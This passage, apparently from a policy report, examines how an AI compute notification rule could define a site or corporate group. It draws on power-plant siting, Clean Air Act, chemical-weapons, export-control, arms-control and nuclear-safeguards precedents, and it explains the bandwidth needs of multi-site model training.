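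Most of Texas is on its own grid, which FERC's orders don't cover. Senate Bill 6 sets its 75-megawatt threshold for "a single site", but the bill doesn't define the phrase either. It does require customers to disclose whether they are pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in the state that could lead them to change or withdraw the current one. This requirement is meant to weed out duplicate requests, but the disclosures would also show a regulator which sites one company is considering.

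In June 2026 the state's utility commission approved a process in which the grid operator, ERCOT, studies projects of 75 megawatts or more in batches. Utility Dive reports that ERCOT was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests, nearly 90% of them from data centers. ERCOT expects to open applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027 and to publish the transmission plan for the first batch that fall. Facilities with no grid connection would generally fall outside the process, though they may still have to register with the commission.

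These power thresholds are lower than those in most AI proposals that use operations per second. At 1,500 watts per chip, 50 megawatts would run about 33,000 H100s and 75 megawatts about 50,000, while the 2024 US proposal's threshold is equivalent to 101,000. A grid operator would therefore already know about a campus near the AI threshold if the campus bought its power from the grid.

### The one-mile rule for small power plants

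PJM took its one-mile radius from an older rule about small power plants, which regulators have applied for more than four decades. The Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) requires utilities to buy electricity from small renewable plants. A plant qualifies only if it and any other facilities at the same site have a combined capacity of no more than 80 megawatts. Congress left FERC to define "the same site."

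In 1980 FERC decided that plants within one mile of each other were at the same site if they used the same energy source and had the same owner or affiliated owners. It treated plants more than a mile apart as being at separate sites, and no one could dispute this.

The rule drew little attention until wind and solar developers began to build groups of neighboring projects. In Wyoming, a landowners' group called the Northern Laramie Range Alliance argued that two wind farms from one developer, Pioneer Wind Park I and II, were a single project above 80 megawatts. FERC rejected the argument in 2012 on distance alone, because the two farms were more than a mile apart.

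Idaho had a similar dispute over a smaller limit. Projects that averaged 10 megawatts or less could sell at a standard published price, and utilities complained that developers were splitting large wind farms into pieces of that size. In 2011 the state's regulators lowered the limit for wind and solar to 100 kilowatts. This stopped the splitting, but it also took the standard price away from projects that really were small.

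In 2020, FERC replaced its rule with one based on three distance ranges. Affiliated plants a mile or less apart still count as one site, and those ten miles or more apart count as separate sites. FERC presumes that plants in between are separate, but a utility or other challenger can present evidence that they belong together. The evidence FERC listed includes physical links, such as shared control systems, transformers, land leases and grid connections, and commercial ones, such as common financing, the same buyer for the power, or construction by the same company within twelve months. A federal appeals court upheld the site rule in 2023, but found that FERC should have assessed the environmental effects of its wider changes to the program.

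The fixed zones at each end settle the question for most developers, so FERC needs its list of factors only for distances in between. An AI notice rule could copy this structure but would do better to reverse the presumption. FERC's version makes the challenger prove the connection, and utilities have a reason to do that because a forced purchase costs them money. Nobody has a comparable incentive to prove that two data centers four miles apart are one project. If the AI rule presumed that they were, as it could for phases on one site, the company would have to explain why they were not.

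FERC also made applicants list their affiliated plants within ten miles, including those too far away to count automatically toward the 80 megawatts. A notice form could ask for the company's other sites in the same way.

The history is weaker evidence about how AI companies would behave. Under PURPA, a developer who stayed below the limit gained a guaranteed buyer for years, which was worth the trouble of moving turbines. A data center developer who stayed below a notification threshold would save some paperwork and keep a plan private. Some would value the privacy, but probably few would redesign a campus to avoid giving notice unless the notice also led to inspections or limits on use.

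### Nearness or connection: *Summit Petroleum*

Under Clean Air Act rules from 1980, several activities count as one source of air pollution if they belong to the same industrial group, are under common control, and are on "contiguous or adjacent" land. For many years, the EPA read "adjacent" to include places that depended on each other. In the 1990s it treated a mineral plant on Utah's Great Salt Lake and a pumping station more than 20 miles away as one source because a dedicated channel joined them.

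Summit Petroleum challenged this reading. The company owned a plant near Rosebush, Michigan, that removed sulfur compounds from natural gas, and about 100 wells that supplied it through underground pipelines. The wells were spread over about 43 square miles, between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, and other people owned the land in between. The plant alone emitted slightly less than the 100 tons of sulfur dioxide a year that would require a major-source permit. The EPA added the wells' emissions, which put the total over the threshold.

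In August 2012 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit ruled 2–1 against the EPA. The majority held that "adjacent" refers to physical nearness, so the relationship between two places doesn't make them adjacent, though it may explain why a company put them where it did. The majority also relied on the EPA's explanation from 1980, when the agency declined to use functional connection as a test because it expected endless detailed arguments. The EPA had said then that it didn't mean to combine activities many miles apart along a pipeline or power line. The dissenting judge thought "adjacent" was ambiguous enough for the court to accept the agency's reading.

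The EPA applied the ruling only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit until another court struck down that policy in 2014. In 2016 the agency wrote a rule for oil and gas under which sites are adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile of each other and share equipment. In 2019 it began defining adjacency by physical nearness in other industries too, but without a fixed distance.

A fiber link between two data centers is much like the pipelines in *Summit Petroleum*. If a notice law used only the word "adjacent", a US court would probably treat two data centers 50 miles apart as separate sites, even if a company trained one model on both. The *Summit* judges were interpreting a word the EPA had chosen. They did not bar regulators from counting connected places together, so drafters who want to do so can make connection a separate test in the rule.

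However, there is a good argument for leaving connections between sites out of the definition of a campus. A company can measure the distance between two buildings before it buys the land, but how much two sites depend on each other can change from month to month. Under the EPA's old approach, companies often had to write to the agency to find out whether they had one source or two, and a campus test that required a letter each time would lose its main advantage.

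### The chemical "plant site"

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, shows how a treaty can count by site. Governments declare the factories that make or use certain chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of them. The treaty defines three levels of facility. A unit is a set of equipment for making a chemical, a plant is a relatively self-contained building or area with one or more units, and a plant site is "the local integration of one or more plants" under one operational control, with common infrastructure such as offices, repair shops, utilities, warehouses, waste treatment and a medical center.

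The definition is based on shared services and control by one operator. It sets no distance limit and doesn't mention land titles, so a road through a chemical works doesn't split the works into two plant sites. Two companies with neighboring plants in one industrial park would normally have two plant sites, even if they bought steam from the same boiler house.

The treaty doesn't always add up production across a site, though. For ordinary organic chemicals, a site has to declare if it made more than 200 tonnes in total in the previous year. Schedule 3 covers chemicals such as phosgene, which have large industrial uses but have also served as weapons or ingredients for them. For these, the threshold is 30 tonnes and, as worded, applies to each plant separately. A site with three plants that each made 25 tonnes of phosgene would stay below it, though the site made 75 tonnes in total. If any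 one plant made more than 30 tonnes, the government declares the whole site.

A notice rule therefore has to define a campus and also specify that the threshold applies to the combined capacity of all its buildings. A rule covering "any campus with a data center above 101,000 H100-equivalents" would still apply the threshold to each building separately, so the four halls in the earlier example would not be covered under any boundary test.

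Chemical sites are in one respect easier to define than AI campuses, because pipes, tanks and waste treatment connect neighboring plants, and an inspector can trace these connections on foot. A chip hall needs power, cooling and a network connection, and a company can supply all three separately to each hall at a moderate extra cost. Shared infrastructure is therefore good evidence that two halls belong together, but its absence is weaker evidence that they are separate than it would be at a chemical site.

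### How researchers decide what is one facility

Researchers who map AI data centers have to draw the same boundaries without access to contracts. Epoch AI, for example, lists the Oracle and Microsoft developments at Abilene separately, though a boundary based only on land or distance would probably have merged them. The split makes sense for estimating OpenAI's computing capacity, but less sense for an inspector who has to visit both developments.

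*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) covers 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. It includes only systems with at least 1% of the computing performance of the leading system at the time, so the minimum size rises as the field grows. It describes training across several sites as spreading one run over several AI supercomputers, which means it treats each supercomputer as being in one location. The largest system in the dataset, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025.

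If a researcher groups two buildings wrongly, the entry can be corrected the next month, and no company changes its plans because of the error. A legal definition is harder to revise, and developers build with it in mind. An authority can still use the datasets as an outside check. If Epoch AI shows six halls on a campus and the notice mentions four, the authority should ask about the other two.

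### What a campus count misses

Counting by campus will sometimes combine the chips of unrelated tenants. If ten tenants each rent space for 12,000 chips from one landlord, the campus has 120,000 chips and the landlord must report it, though no tenant could use more than a tenth of them. This does little harm, because the landlord files only one form and the authority learns that the tenants are separate. A license requirement could do more harm, since each tenant might then face rules meant for a far larger operation.

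The opposite mistake occurs when a boundary depends on who owns the buildings, as PJM's does. Three unaffiliated companies could own neighboring halls with 40,000 chips each and rent all of them to the same AI developer. PJM's one-mile circle would contain 120,000 chips, but under its rule they would count as three sites of 40,000. A boundary that ignored ownership would group the three halls together, but it would also group unrelated buildings. Because giving notice is a small burden, ignoring ownership seems better within a short distance such as a mile. Ownership can matter more as the distance grows.

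Counting by campus misses capacity that a company has spread across the country. A company with ten campuses of 90,000 H100s each would have 900,000 chips, nearly nine times the threshold, and would never have to file a notice. Splitting a project this way is much harder than dividing it among halls, because each campus needs its own land, grid connection and permits. But AI companies increasingly have to do it. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the leading system in 2030 would need about 9 gigawatts if growth continued, and expected companies to respond by spreading training over several locations.

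## Counting everything under common ownership or control

A rule that adds up everything a company controls would cover a company with ten campuses of 90,000 H100s each, however far apart they are. But the drafters have to define "the company". One firm may own the land under an AI data center, another the buildings and a third the chips, while a fourth rents the computing power. If the rule attributes the chips to the wrong firm, each campus can have a different owner with a total of only 90,000.

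### Who owns what at Abilene

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is a good example because the companies there have announced most of the arrangement. Lancium, an energy and land company, owns the ground. Crusoe, a data center developer, is putting up eight buildings with a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. A joint venture between Crusoe and the investors Blue Owl Capital and Primary Digital Infrastructure owns the buildings and raised about $15 billion for them. Oracle leases the buildings, fills them with Nvidia chips and runs the servers as part of its cloud service. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle. Epoch AI's list names Oracle as the site's owner, although Oracle owns the chips and not the buildings.

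| Role | Company at Abilene | What a count by this company captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | Lancium | Everything on its land, whoever uses it | The same users' sites on other land |
| Developer | Crusoe | The buildings for Oracle and an expansion for Microsoft | OpenAI's sites from other developers |
| Special-purpose financing company | The joint venture | The eight buildings | Every other project |
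| Operator | Oracle, for the servers | All servers Oracle runs, even for unrelated customers | Capacity OpenAI rents from other clouds |
| Chip owner | Oracle | All chips Oracle owns | Chips that Oracle or OpenAI leases from someone else |
| Cloud tenant | OpenAI | What OpenAI rents from any provider | Other tenants' capacity at the same sites |
| Final user | OpenAI's staff and customers | Each user's own share, usually tiny | Nearly the whole site |

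The financing company is the worst entity to count capacity by. Lenders like a borrower that owns only one project, because this protects their collateral from trouble elsewhere in the group. A developer with ten campuses may well have ten such companies for reasons unrelated to any reporting duty. Even a simple power contract can be in an unfamiliar name. The one for Meta's New Mexico data center, for example, is in the name of a subsidiary called Greater Kudu LLC.

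Counting by the owner of the chips is more promising, since the threshold measures chips. But a separate financing company can own them. In January 2026 the investment firm Apollo announced a $3.5 billion financing for Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that was buying $5.4 billion of data center equipment, including Nvidia chips, to lease to a subsidiary of xAI. A rule that counted only what xAI owns would leave out those chips.

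Only a count by tenant would add the capacity OpenAI rents at Abilene to what it rents from Microsoft, Amazon and other providers. Each provider can easily count its own customers' use because it already measures it for billing, as Heim and Egan noted in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (2023). To catch customers who deliberately split their use among providers to stay below the reporting threshold, they wanted providers to share information about customers close to it, using cryptography so that each provider learns only whether such a customer also uses a lot of computing power elsewhere. This works for data centers already running. For advance notice, the authority would need the lease or capacity contract, which companies often sign before the chips arrive.

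Timing also affects who should have to file. The land and the developer are usually settled first. When the investors at Abilene announced the first two buildings in October 2024, they described the tenant only as a Fortune 100 company. If only the chip owner had to file, the duty could begin too late for inspections during construction, so the developer may have to file first and the chip owner and main tenant add to the notice afterward.

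US export officials have faced the same division of roles. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. In the rule, BIS (2025) observed that different parties may own a data center, guard it, own its chips, secure its software and have access to its computing power. BIS wanted the owner of the chips to apply for approval and to name the other companies if it couldn't vouch for everything itself. If a different company operated the chips, both needed authorization. The rule also had an advance-notice duty that applied company by company. A firm with approval to build data centers around the world would have had to notify BIS 180 days before any chips went to a new one.

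A notice form could use the same approach, with one company filing and listing the others. The 510,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene would then count toward both Oracle's total and OpenAI's, which is harmless unless someone adds the two totals to estimate national capacity.

### Tests of control

Even when the companies are named, it can be hard to decide whether two of them count as one, as with Meta's Hyperion campus. In October 2025 Meta put the project into a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80% and Meta holds 20%. Meta manages the construction and will lease the whole campus, initially for four years with options to extend.

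The simplest test is the share of equity, because an authority can usually apply a percentage without interpreting a contract. US Treasury sanctions, for example, extend to any company in which sanctioned people together own at least 50%. But a 50% test would count Hyperion toward Blue Owl's funds and not toward Meta, the only company that will use it. Blue Owl has also invested in Abilene, so adding up computing capacity by investor could combine Meta's with OpenAI's, though the two are competitors.

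Rules about affiliates often use a lower ownership threshold. FERC's usual definition of an affiliate includes anyone with at least 10% of a company's voting shares. At that level, Meta's 20% stake would probably add Hyperion to Meta's total. A 10% threshold might also count together companies that make their own decisions. Microsoft, for example, held about 27% of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, but doesn't run it.

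A test based on the power to direct can avoid both mistakes. US securities regulators define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through shares, a contract or otherwise. To apply such a test, the authority has to read the contracts, and people can disagree about whether they give control. Meta keeps the Hyperion venture off its balance sheet because it concluded that it doesn't direct the activities that matter most to the venture's economic performance. A notification authority could reasonably conclude that Meta does control the venture, since the authority cares about who decides what goes into the data halls, and much less about who gains if the buildings rise in value.

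Beneficial ownership, a test from the law on money laundering and shell companies, identifies the people behind a company, usually anyone who owns at least 25% or has substantial control. The test is useful when a small company with an unknown owner orders 20,000 chips, but it produces odd results for the biggest AI companies. Microsoft has no 25% shareholder, while Elon Musk's position at both xAI and Tesla could mean that their data centers are counted together. That might be right if Musk moved chips between the two companies, but a shared chief executive is weak evidence that he does.

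The authority could instead count each site toward its main user, such as any company that has reserved more than half of the site's capacity. Hyperion would then count toward Meta and Abilene toward OpenAI, however they were financed. This test works poorly for ordinary cloud data centers, where no customer has reserved half. The company a site counts toward can also change when a lease ends, even if nothing is built.

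Every test of control has the problem, to some degree, that control of a campus can change quickly without any construction. Two companies with 60,000 H100s each would pass a threshold of 101,000 by merging. A rule that counts by control therefore needs to require notification after a merger or a new lease as well as before construction.

### The EPA's narrower test of common control

Air regulators used a broad test of control for decades and then narrowed it. In 1980, the EPA made common control part of its test for a single source of pollution. It chose to decide control case by case, guided by the securities regulators' definition, rather than set a percentage of ownership.

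Its regional offices came to find control in many kinds of business ties. In a 1995 letter to Iowa officials, the office for that region presumed common control when one company set up operations on another's land. The companies could rebut the presumption, and the letter listed questions to consider, such as whether they shared managers, workers or equipment and whether one depended on the other.

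The EPA confirmed a much narrower reading in April 2018. Meadowbrook Energy planned to process gas from the Keystone landfill in Pennsylvania, and state regulators had to decide whether the landfill and the processing operation were one source. William Wehrum, the head of the EPA's air office, wrote to them that control means the power to dictate decisions that could affect whether air pollution rules apply or whether a company complies with them. Under this definition, one business could depend on another for its raw material without either controlling the other.

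The EPA's 1995 and 2018 approaches would treat Abilene differently. In 1995 the agency would have started from the fact that Oracle's chips are in someone else's buildings on someone else's land. In 2018 it would have asked whether one company had power over particular decisions of the other. For an AI notice, the equivalent would be the power to decide how many chips a site holds and who may use them. That test would leave out the landlord, the lenders and the security contractor, none of whom knows much about the chips.

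The narrow test can miss economic influence, though. A developer that gets 90% of its income from one AI company will probably do what that company wants, even if no contract requires it to. The EPA had a good reason to ignore this sort of influence, because a finding of common control can make a company liable for pollution it can't reduce. A notice creates no such liability, so an AI rule could use a broader test, at least as a presumption.

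### Tariffs that add up affiliates

Electric utilities have begun to count electricity demand by corporate group as well as by site, to protect their other customers. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) lists aggregation clauses among the features commonly combined in new tariffs for large customers.

AEP Ohio's data center tariff applies to new or expanded loads above 25 megawatts, enough to power roughly 17,000 H100s at 1,500 watts each. To calculate the minimum charge, the utility adds together the new loads of companies that are affiliated or under common ownership. The tariff also covers new facilities at one location that are each below 25 megawatts but together exceed it, so a customer cannot avoid the tariff by putting each building in a different subsidiary.

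Indiana Michigan Power's tariff, which Indiana regulators approved in February 2025, applies to new or expanding customers with at least 70 megawatts at one site or at least 150 megawatts in total, according to the New Mexico survey. A customer with three 60-megawatt sites would be below the first limit at each site, but the tariff would still apply because the sites total 180 megawatts. The second limit happens to be close to the 2024 US threshold for AI clusters.

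This pair of limits suits an AI notice rule because one covers single large campuses and the other covers companies with many medium-sized ones. The companies most affected also seem able to accept it, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the parties to the settlement behind the Indiana tariff.

A rule that adds up capacity across sites must also define whose sites count. The survey describes how affiliates are treated in Ohio, but its summary of the Indiana tariff mentions only an "aggregated basis". If a utility combined only sites contracted under the same legal name, three subsidiaries of one company could each have 60 megawatts and stay outside the tariff.

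Utilities also count only their own customers. AEP Ohio and Indiana Michigan Power have the same parent, American Electric Power, but a data center company's load in Columbus doesn't count toward its total in Indiana. A national AI authority could add up sites across state lines, but it would have less leverage. A utility can ask about affiliates before it connects a building, and it can demand collateral. AEP Ohio also requires proof, such as a deed or lease, that the applicant controls the land. An AI authority without a license to withhold would depend mostly on honest answers and penalties for false ones. (Finding the true owner when the answers are false is a separate problem.)

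### How US chip export rules count

Export officials measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The AI Diffusion Rule used TPP to set limits for single buyers, corporate groups and countries, and the differences between these limits matter for splitting.

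In most countries other than China and others under a US arms embargo, a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The exemption treated the company that owned the chips as the buyer. BIS added up shipments to that company from every seller, so a buyer couldn't stay below the limit by splitting its order among suppliers. The buyer also had to certify that a new order would not take it over the limit, and to notify BIS when it reached the limit.

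Critics objected that separate buyers could each use the exemption. BIS examined a buyer's ultimate parent to exclude companies with headquarters in an embargoed country, but it applied the quantity limit to each buyer separately. Ten companies in one group could have bought 17,000 H100s in a year. Buying 101,000 would have taken 60 buyers in one year or 20 buyers over three years.

Sellers had to notify BIS of exempt shipments above 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s, so the agency could have noticed 20 new companies with the same address. US export law also bans transactions intended to evade it, but BIS would have had to prove that intent. Small exempt orders also did not count toward the national limits. Since BIS never enforced the rule, there is no evidence of how many buyers would have used the exemption this way.

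BIS did count by group elsewhere in the same rule. A company with approval to build data centers around the world could put no more than 7% of its total AI computing power, including that of its parents and subsidiaries, in any one country outside the United States and 18 close allies. BIS could have written the small-order exemption the same way, but a small buyer would then have had to find out what every other company in its group had ordered.

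BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. FDD (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, argues that the announcement left unclear whether American companies still needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese firms' overseas subsidiaries. Orders to Southeast Asia, where many of these subsidiaries are, surged over the following year, though how many of the chips went to them is unclear. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that sales to these subsidiaries did require a license. The requirement depends on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, wherever the buyer is. It dated from 2023, so the confusion came from uncertainty about which rules remained in force. A notification rule that counts computing capacity by group will need a definition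 of a group that stays in force when other rules change.

The newest rule covers companies that use chips without owning them. BIS had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent them abroad. On November 19, 2026, BIS closed much of this gap and formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule.

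BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply chips when the supplier knows they are for a data center that will give such a company significant computing power, directly or indirectly. The test again depends on the company's ultimate parent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That is less than 1% of the capacity that would have triggered a report under the 2024 US proposal.

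BIS adds up a customer's capacity across data centers and compares the total with its threshold only if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities on a network that share resources, balance work among themselves and copy data as a unified whole. If one customer rented the equivalent of 500 H100s in each of four linked data centers, the total would be 2,000 and the supplier would need a license. If the four data centers were not linked, each would be below the threshold, although the customer would have the same number of chips.

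Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether their sites count as linked, and to consider whether to separate the computing power they supply to these customers from the rest. This is ordinary legal advice, and it shows how a legal definition can affect the way companies arrange their services. The rule handles changes of use well. If a data center begins supplying these customers above the threshold after the chips arrive, the owner, operator or whoever makes the transfer needs a license at that point. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, so the way it adds up sites could still change.

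### One command or several: Zapad 2017

Arms control negotiators have also used common control to decide what to count together. The Vienna Document is an agreement among the countries of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe to reduce the risk of war by making military activity more predictable. Under its 2011 version, a government must give at least 42 days' notice of an exercise involving 9,000 or more troops, and must invite foreign observers if it involves 13,000 or more. Troops are counted together if they take part in a single exercise activity under a single operational command.

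Russia and Belarus held an exercise called Zapad from September 14 to 20, 2017. They declared 12,700 troops, about 7,200 Belarusian and 5,500 Russian, which was 300 below the number that requires observers. Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defense minister, put the figure at more than 100,000. Many later Western estimates were lower but still in the tens of thousands. Russia rejected the higher figures. Belarus invited some observers even though the declared number didn't require it.

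The two sides disagreed partly about facts and partly about what to count. Russia held other exercises during the same weeks, including airborne and naval ones, and Western governments regarded many of them as parts of Zapad. Under the Vienna Document, Russia could treat them as separate if each had its own operational command, and Russia itself decides who commands what.

A rule that counted AI sites by the operator's name would have the same weakness. A company could give each campus its own operating subsidiary, with its own manager, and still direct all of them from headquarters. Negotiators could avoid this by counting all sites under the same parent company. If the Vienna Document had similarly counted all troops that one general staff had on exercise at the same time, Russia's total would have been much higher. But a large army always has units training somewhere, so its routine training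 would count as one very large exercise that never ended.

A corporate group's computing capacity is easier to add up than an army's training, because the sites are fixed and each has a capacity. But some companies have hundreds of small sites, and a cloud provider far above the threshold would have to report every server room unless the rule also set a minimum size for listed sites. With a minimum of 1,000 H100s, for instance, the provider could leave out most of its minor locations, and a project would have to be split into more than a hundred pieces to go unreported.

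### State-wide totals in nuclear safeguards

Counting by owner is much less meaningful where the state owns the companies. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom compete and all run data centers, but the same government body supervises all three on the state's behalf. Under a strict equity test, they would count as one owner, while under a test based on who makes daily decisions, they would probably count as three. Other governments would have little chance of checking which count was right.

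Nuclear safeguards avoid the question of common ownership or control for small exemptions by setting limits for the whole country. INFCIRC/153 is the 1972 model for the agreements under which the IAEA checks that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons. Under paragraph 37, a government can ask the agency to exempt a national total of up to one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, with separate limits of ten metric tons for natural uranium and 20 for thorium.

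The kilogram is adjusted for how useful the material would be in a weapon. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as its weight multiplied by its enrichment, so five kilograms at 20% use up the whole allowance. Below 20%, the multiplier is five times the square of the enrichment. For reactor fuel at 5%, that gives:

5 × 0.05² = 0.0125

A government could therefore exempt 80 kilograms of this fuel. H100-equivalents do a similar job for chips.

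If ten laboratories each have 300 grams of plutonium, the government can get an exemption for three of them, but a fourth would take the total to 1.2 kilograms, which is over the limit. It doesn't matter whether the laboratories have one owner or ten. Paragraph 37 thus stops a government from using many small exemptions to take a large amount of material out of inspection. By contrast, the same document applies a limit to each place when it defines a facility, which includes any location that customarily uses more than one effective kilogram, measured in much the same way.

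An AI treaty could likewise let each government leave small clusters off its register, for example those below 1,000 H100-equivalents, as long as the unreported total stayed below 50,000. The AI Diffusion Rule set a similar limit on licensed exports to most individual countries, 790 million TPP (about 50,000 H100s) from 2025 to 2027. BIS did not count small exempt orders toward that limit, whereas paragraph 37 limits the total amount of exempt material.

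The nuclear version works because governments already keep national accounts of nuclear material, down to small quantities. Few governments have anything comparable for AI chips. To show that its small clusters totaled less than 50,000 H100-equivalents, a government would first have to find them, which would take much of the effort the exemption was meant to save. It could use sales records to find new chips, but older and resold chips would be harder to trace.

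Country-wide totals suit treaties better than domestic law because they don't identify which company should file a notice. They also treat a hundred unconnected clusters of 1,000 chips like one cluster of 100,000. How much that matters depends on how well chips in separate places can work on the same model.

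## How separate sites can train one model

Chips in separate buildings can train one model together, and several AI companies already do this. How well it works depends mainly on how much data the sites have to exchange and how often. Since 2023, researchers have cut that traffic by a factor of a hundred or more, which helps both companies with several campuses and volunteers who pool their chips over the internet.

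### Why chips have to exchange data

A language model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by repeating one step, often hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, predict each next word, and calculate how to change every parameter to make those predictions slightly better. The list of these changes, with one number for each parameter, is called the gradient. The chips apply the changes and start the next step with a new batch.

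The chips have to exchange data partly because a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Developers divide it among many chips, which pass partial results to one another many times within a step. Training a single copy of the model would take far too long, so developers also run many copies at once, each on a different part of the batch. Engineers call this data parallelism. At the end of each step, the chips average the gradients from all the copies and make the same change to each one, so the copies stay identical.

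This traffic made it easier to train a model in a single building. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server, and tens of gigabytes per second between servers in the same data center. An internet connection of a few hundred megabits per second is roughly a thousand times slower than the links between servers. Distance also adds delay. Chips in one data center can reach each other in a few microseconds, while a signal takes about 500 microseconds to cross 100 kilometers of fiber.

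A single building also made it easier to keep the chips synchronized. No copy can start the next step until every copy has finished the current one, so one broken chip can stop the whole run. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Engineers can recover quickly when one company owns all the chips, the chips are identical and there are spares nearby.

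Most of the traffic can stay within each site if every site holds at least one complete copy of the model. The chips running a copy exchange data constantly, but only the gradient has to travel between sites, once per training step.

### One developer or many volunteers

Kryś and colleagues distinguish distributed from decentralized training, which policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one company coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, many contributors supply chips and no central body runs the project.

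Training across one company's sites and training across volunteers' computers use many of the same methods, but they cause different problems for a notification rule. A rule that counts computing capacity by who controls it can add up one company's sites, but it would treat each volunteer as a separate, very small operator.

Volunteer projects still tend to have someone in charge. Kryś and colleagues noted in 2025 that no training project had become fully decentralized. Agora, a system from the company Pluralis Research, is open to anyone with a suitable chip, but a program called the Authorizer admits each participant and assigns it part of the model. A rule could therefore put the duty to notify on whoever runs admissions, though that would not work for a project with no such role.

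### How fast the link has to be

If each site holds a full copy of the model, the link between them needs a speed of:

link speed = bits exchanged ÷ (steps between exchanges × seconds per step)

Take a model with a trillion (10^12) parameters. At 2 bytes, or 16 bits, per number, its gradient is 16 terabits. If a step takes 30 seconds and the sites exchange the gradient at every step, they need:

16 × 10^12 ÷ (1 × 30) ≈ 530 gigabits per second

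If they exchange data only once every 100 steps, they need:

16 × 10^12 ÷ (100 × 30) ≈ 5 gigabits per second

The higher figure is nearly 9,000 times a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, but it is modest for a large company. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, a standard pair of optical fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second each, or about 51 terabits per second. The trillion-parameter model would use about 1% of that. A company with its own fiber can therefore train a model of this size across two sites by the ordinary method, exchanging data at every step.

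The formula gives the lowest workable speed, because it assumes that data flows the whole time the chips are computing. If the chips have to stop for each exchange and the developer accepts only a 5% delay, the link has to be 20 times as fast, or about 11 terabits per second. Each site's traffic also grows with the number of sites. Sites usually pass data around a ring, and each sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, where N is the number of sites. With two sites this equals the size of the gradient, and with eight it is 1.75 times as much.

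The formula omits distance, which adds only about 5 milliseconds of delay per 1,000 kilometers, a tiny amount compared with a 30-second step. Two sites 1,000 kilometers apart with a fast link can work together better than two neighboring buildings with a slow one. A one-mile boundary may be a good test of whether two halls share a campus, but it is a poor test of whether they can train the same model.

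### What AI companies have disclosed

Google trained its first Gemini models across several data centers in 2023. It kept each copy of the model within a group of 4,096 chips and exchanged gradients between groups at every step. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several buildings in the same way. Epoch AI suspects there were two to four buildings, close together and perhaps all on one campus in New Albany, Ohio. If they were all on one campus, counting computing capacity by campus would have captured the whole run.

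Google's other sites are farther apart. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry, describes three Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, and a fourth about 50 miles away. Google has been linking sites in the region with high-speed fiber. These distances exceed both PJM's one-mile circle and FERC's ten-mile limit for small power plants, but a count by owner would include all four sites.

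Microsoft has been the most open about its plans. It wants to join its largest AI data centers, which it calls Fairwater, into one network to train models across regions. Scott Guthrie, who runs its cloud business, said in 2025 that the network could carry up to 400 terabits per second. That is about 750 times what the trillion-parameter example needs, although the figure is probably for the whole network, not a single link. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said Microsoft had signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers.

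In May 2025, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. This is better evidence about training across distant sites than anything Google or OpenAI has published. However, it was a test, and Nvidia had a commercial interest in its success because it sells both the chips and the networking equipment.

These disclosures show that multi-site training is normal practice at the largest companies. But it is hard to tell from them how often counting by campus would miss a training run, because "several data centers" can mean four halls on one campus or sites in different states.

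### A 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites

In October 2025, Epoch AI worked out whether a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over much of the eastern United States. It picked 23 gas power plants, from Illinois to Georgia, each with 300 to 800 megawatts of seldom-used capacity. It imagined a data center beside each plant and 4,800 kilometers of fiber connecting the sites.

Epoch AI assumed a 100-day run with an exchange at every step, training a model with 72 trillion parameters, much larger than any model whose size was public. It estimated that the chips would finish a step in about five seconds, based on research on how much text a single step can usefully cover. It allowed a pause of 250 milliseconds for each exchange, so that the run would take at most five days longer than on a single site.

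The gradient would be about 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10^15 bits). To send it in time, neighboring sites would need links of 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Sending the data would take about 190 milliseconds, and the distance would add only 24 milliseconds. Epoch AI estimated that the fiber and switches would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers without their chips.

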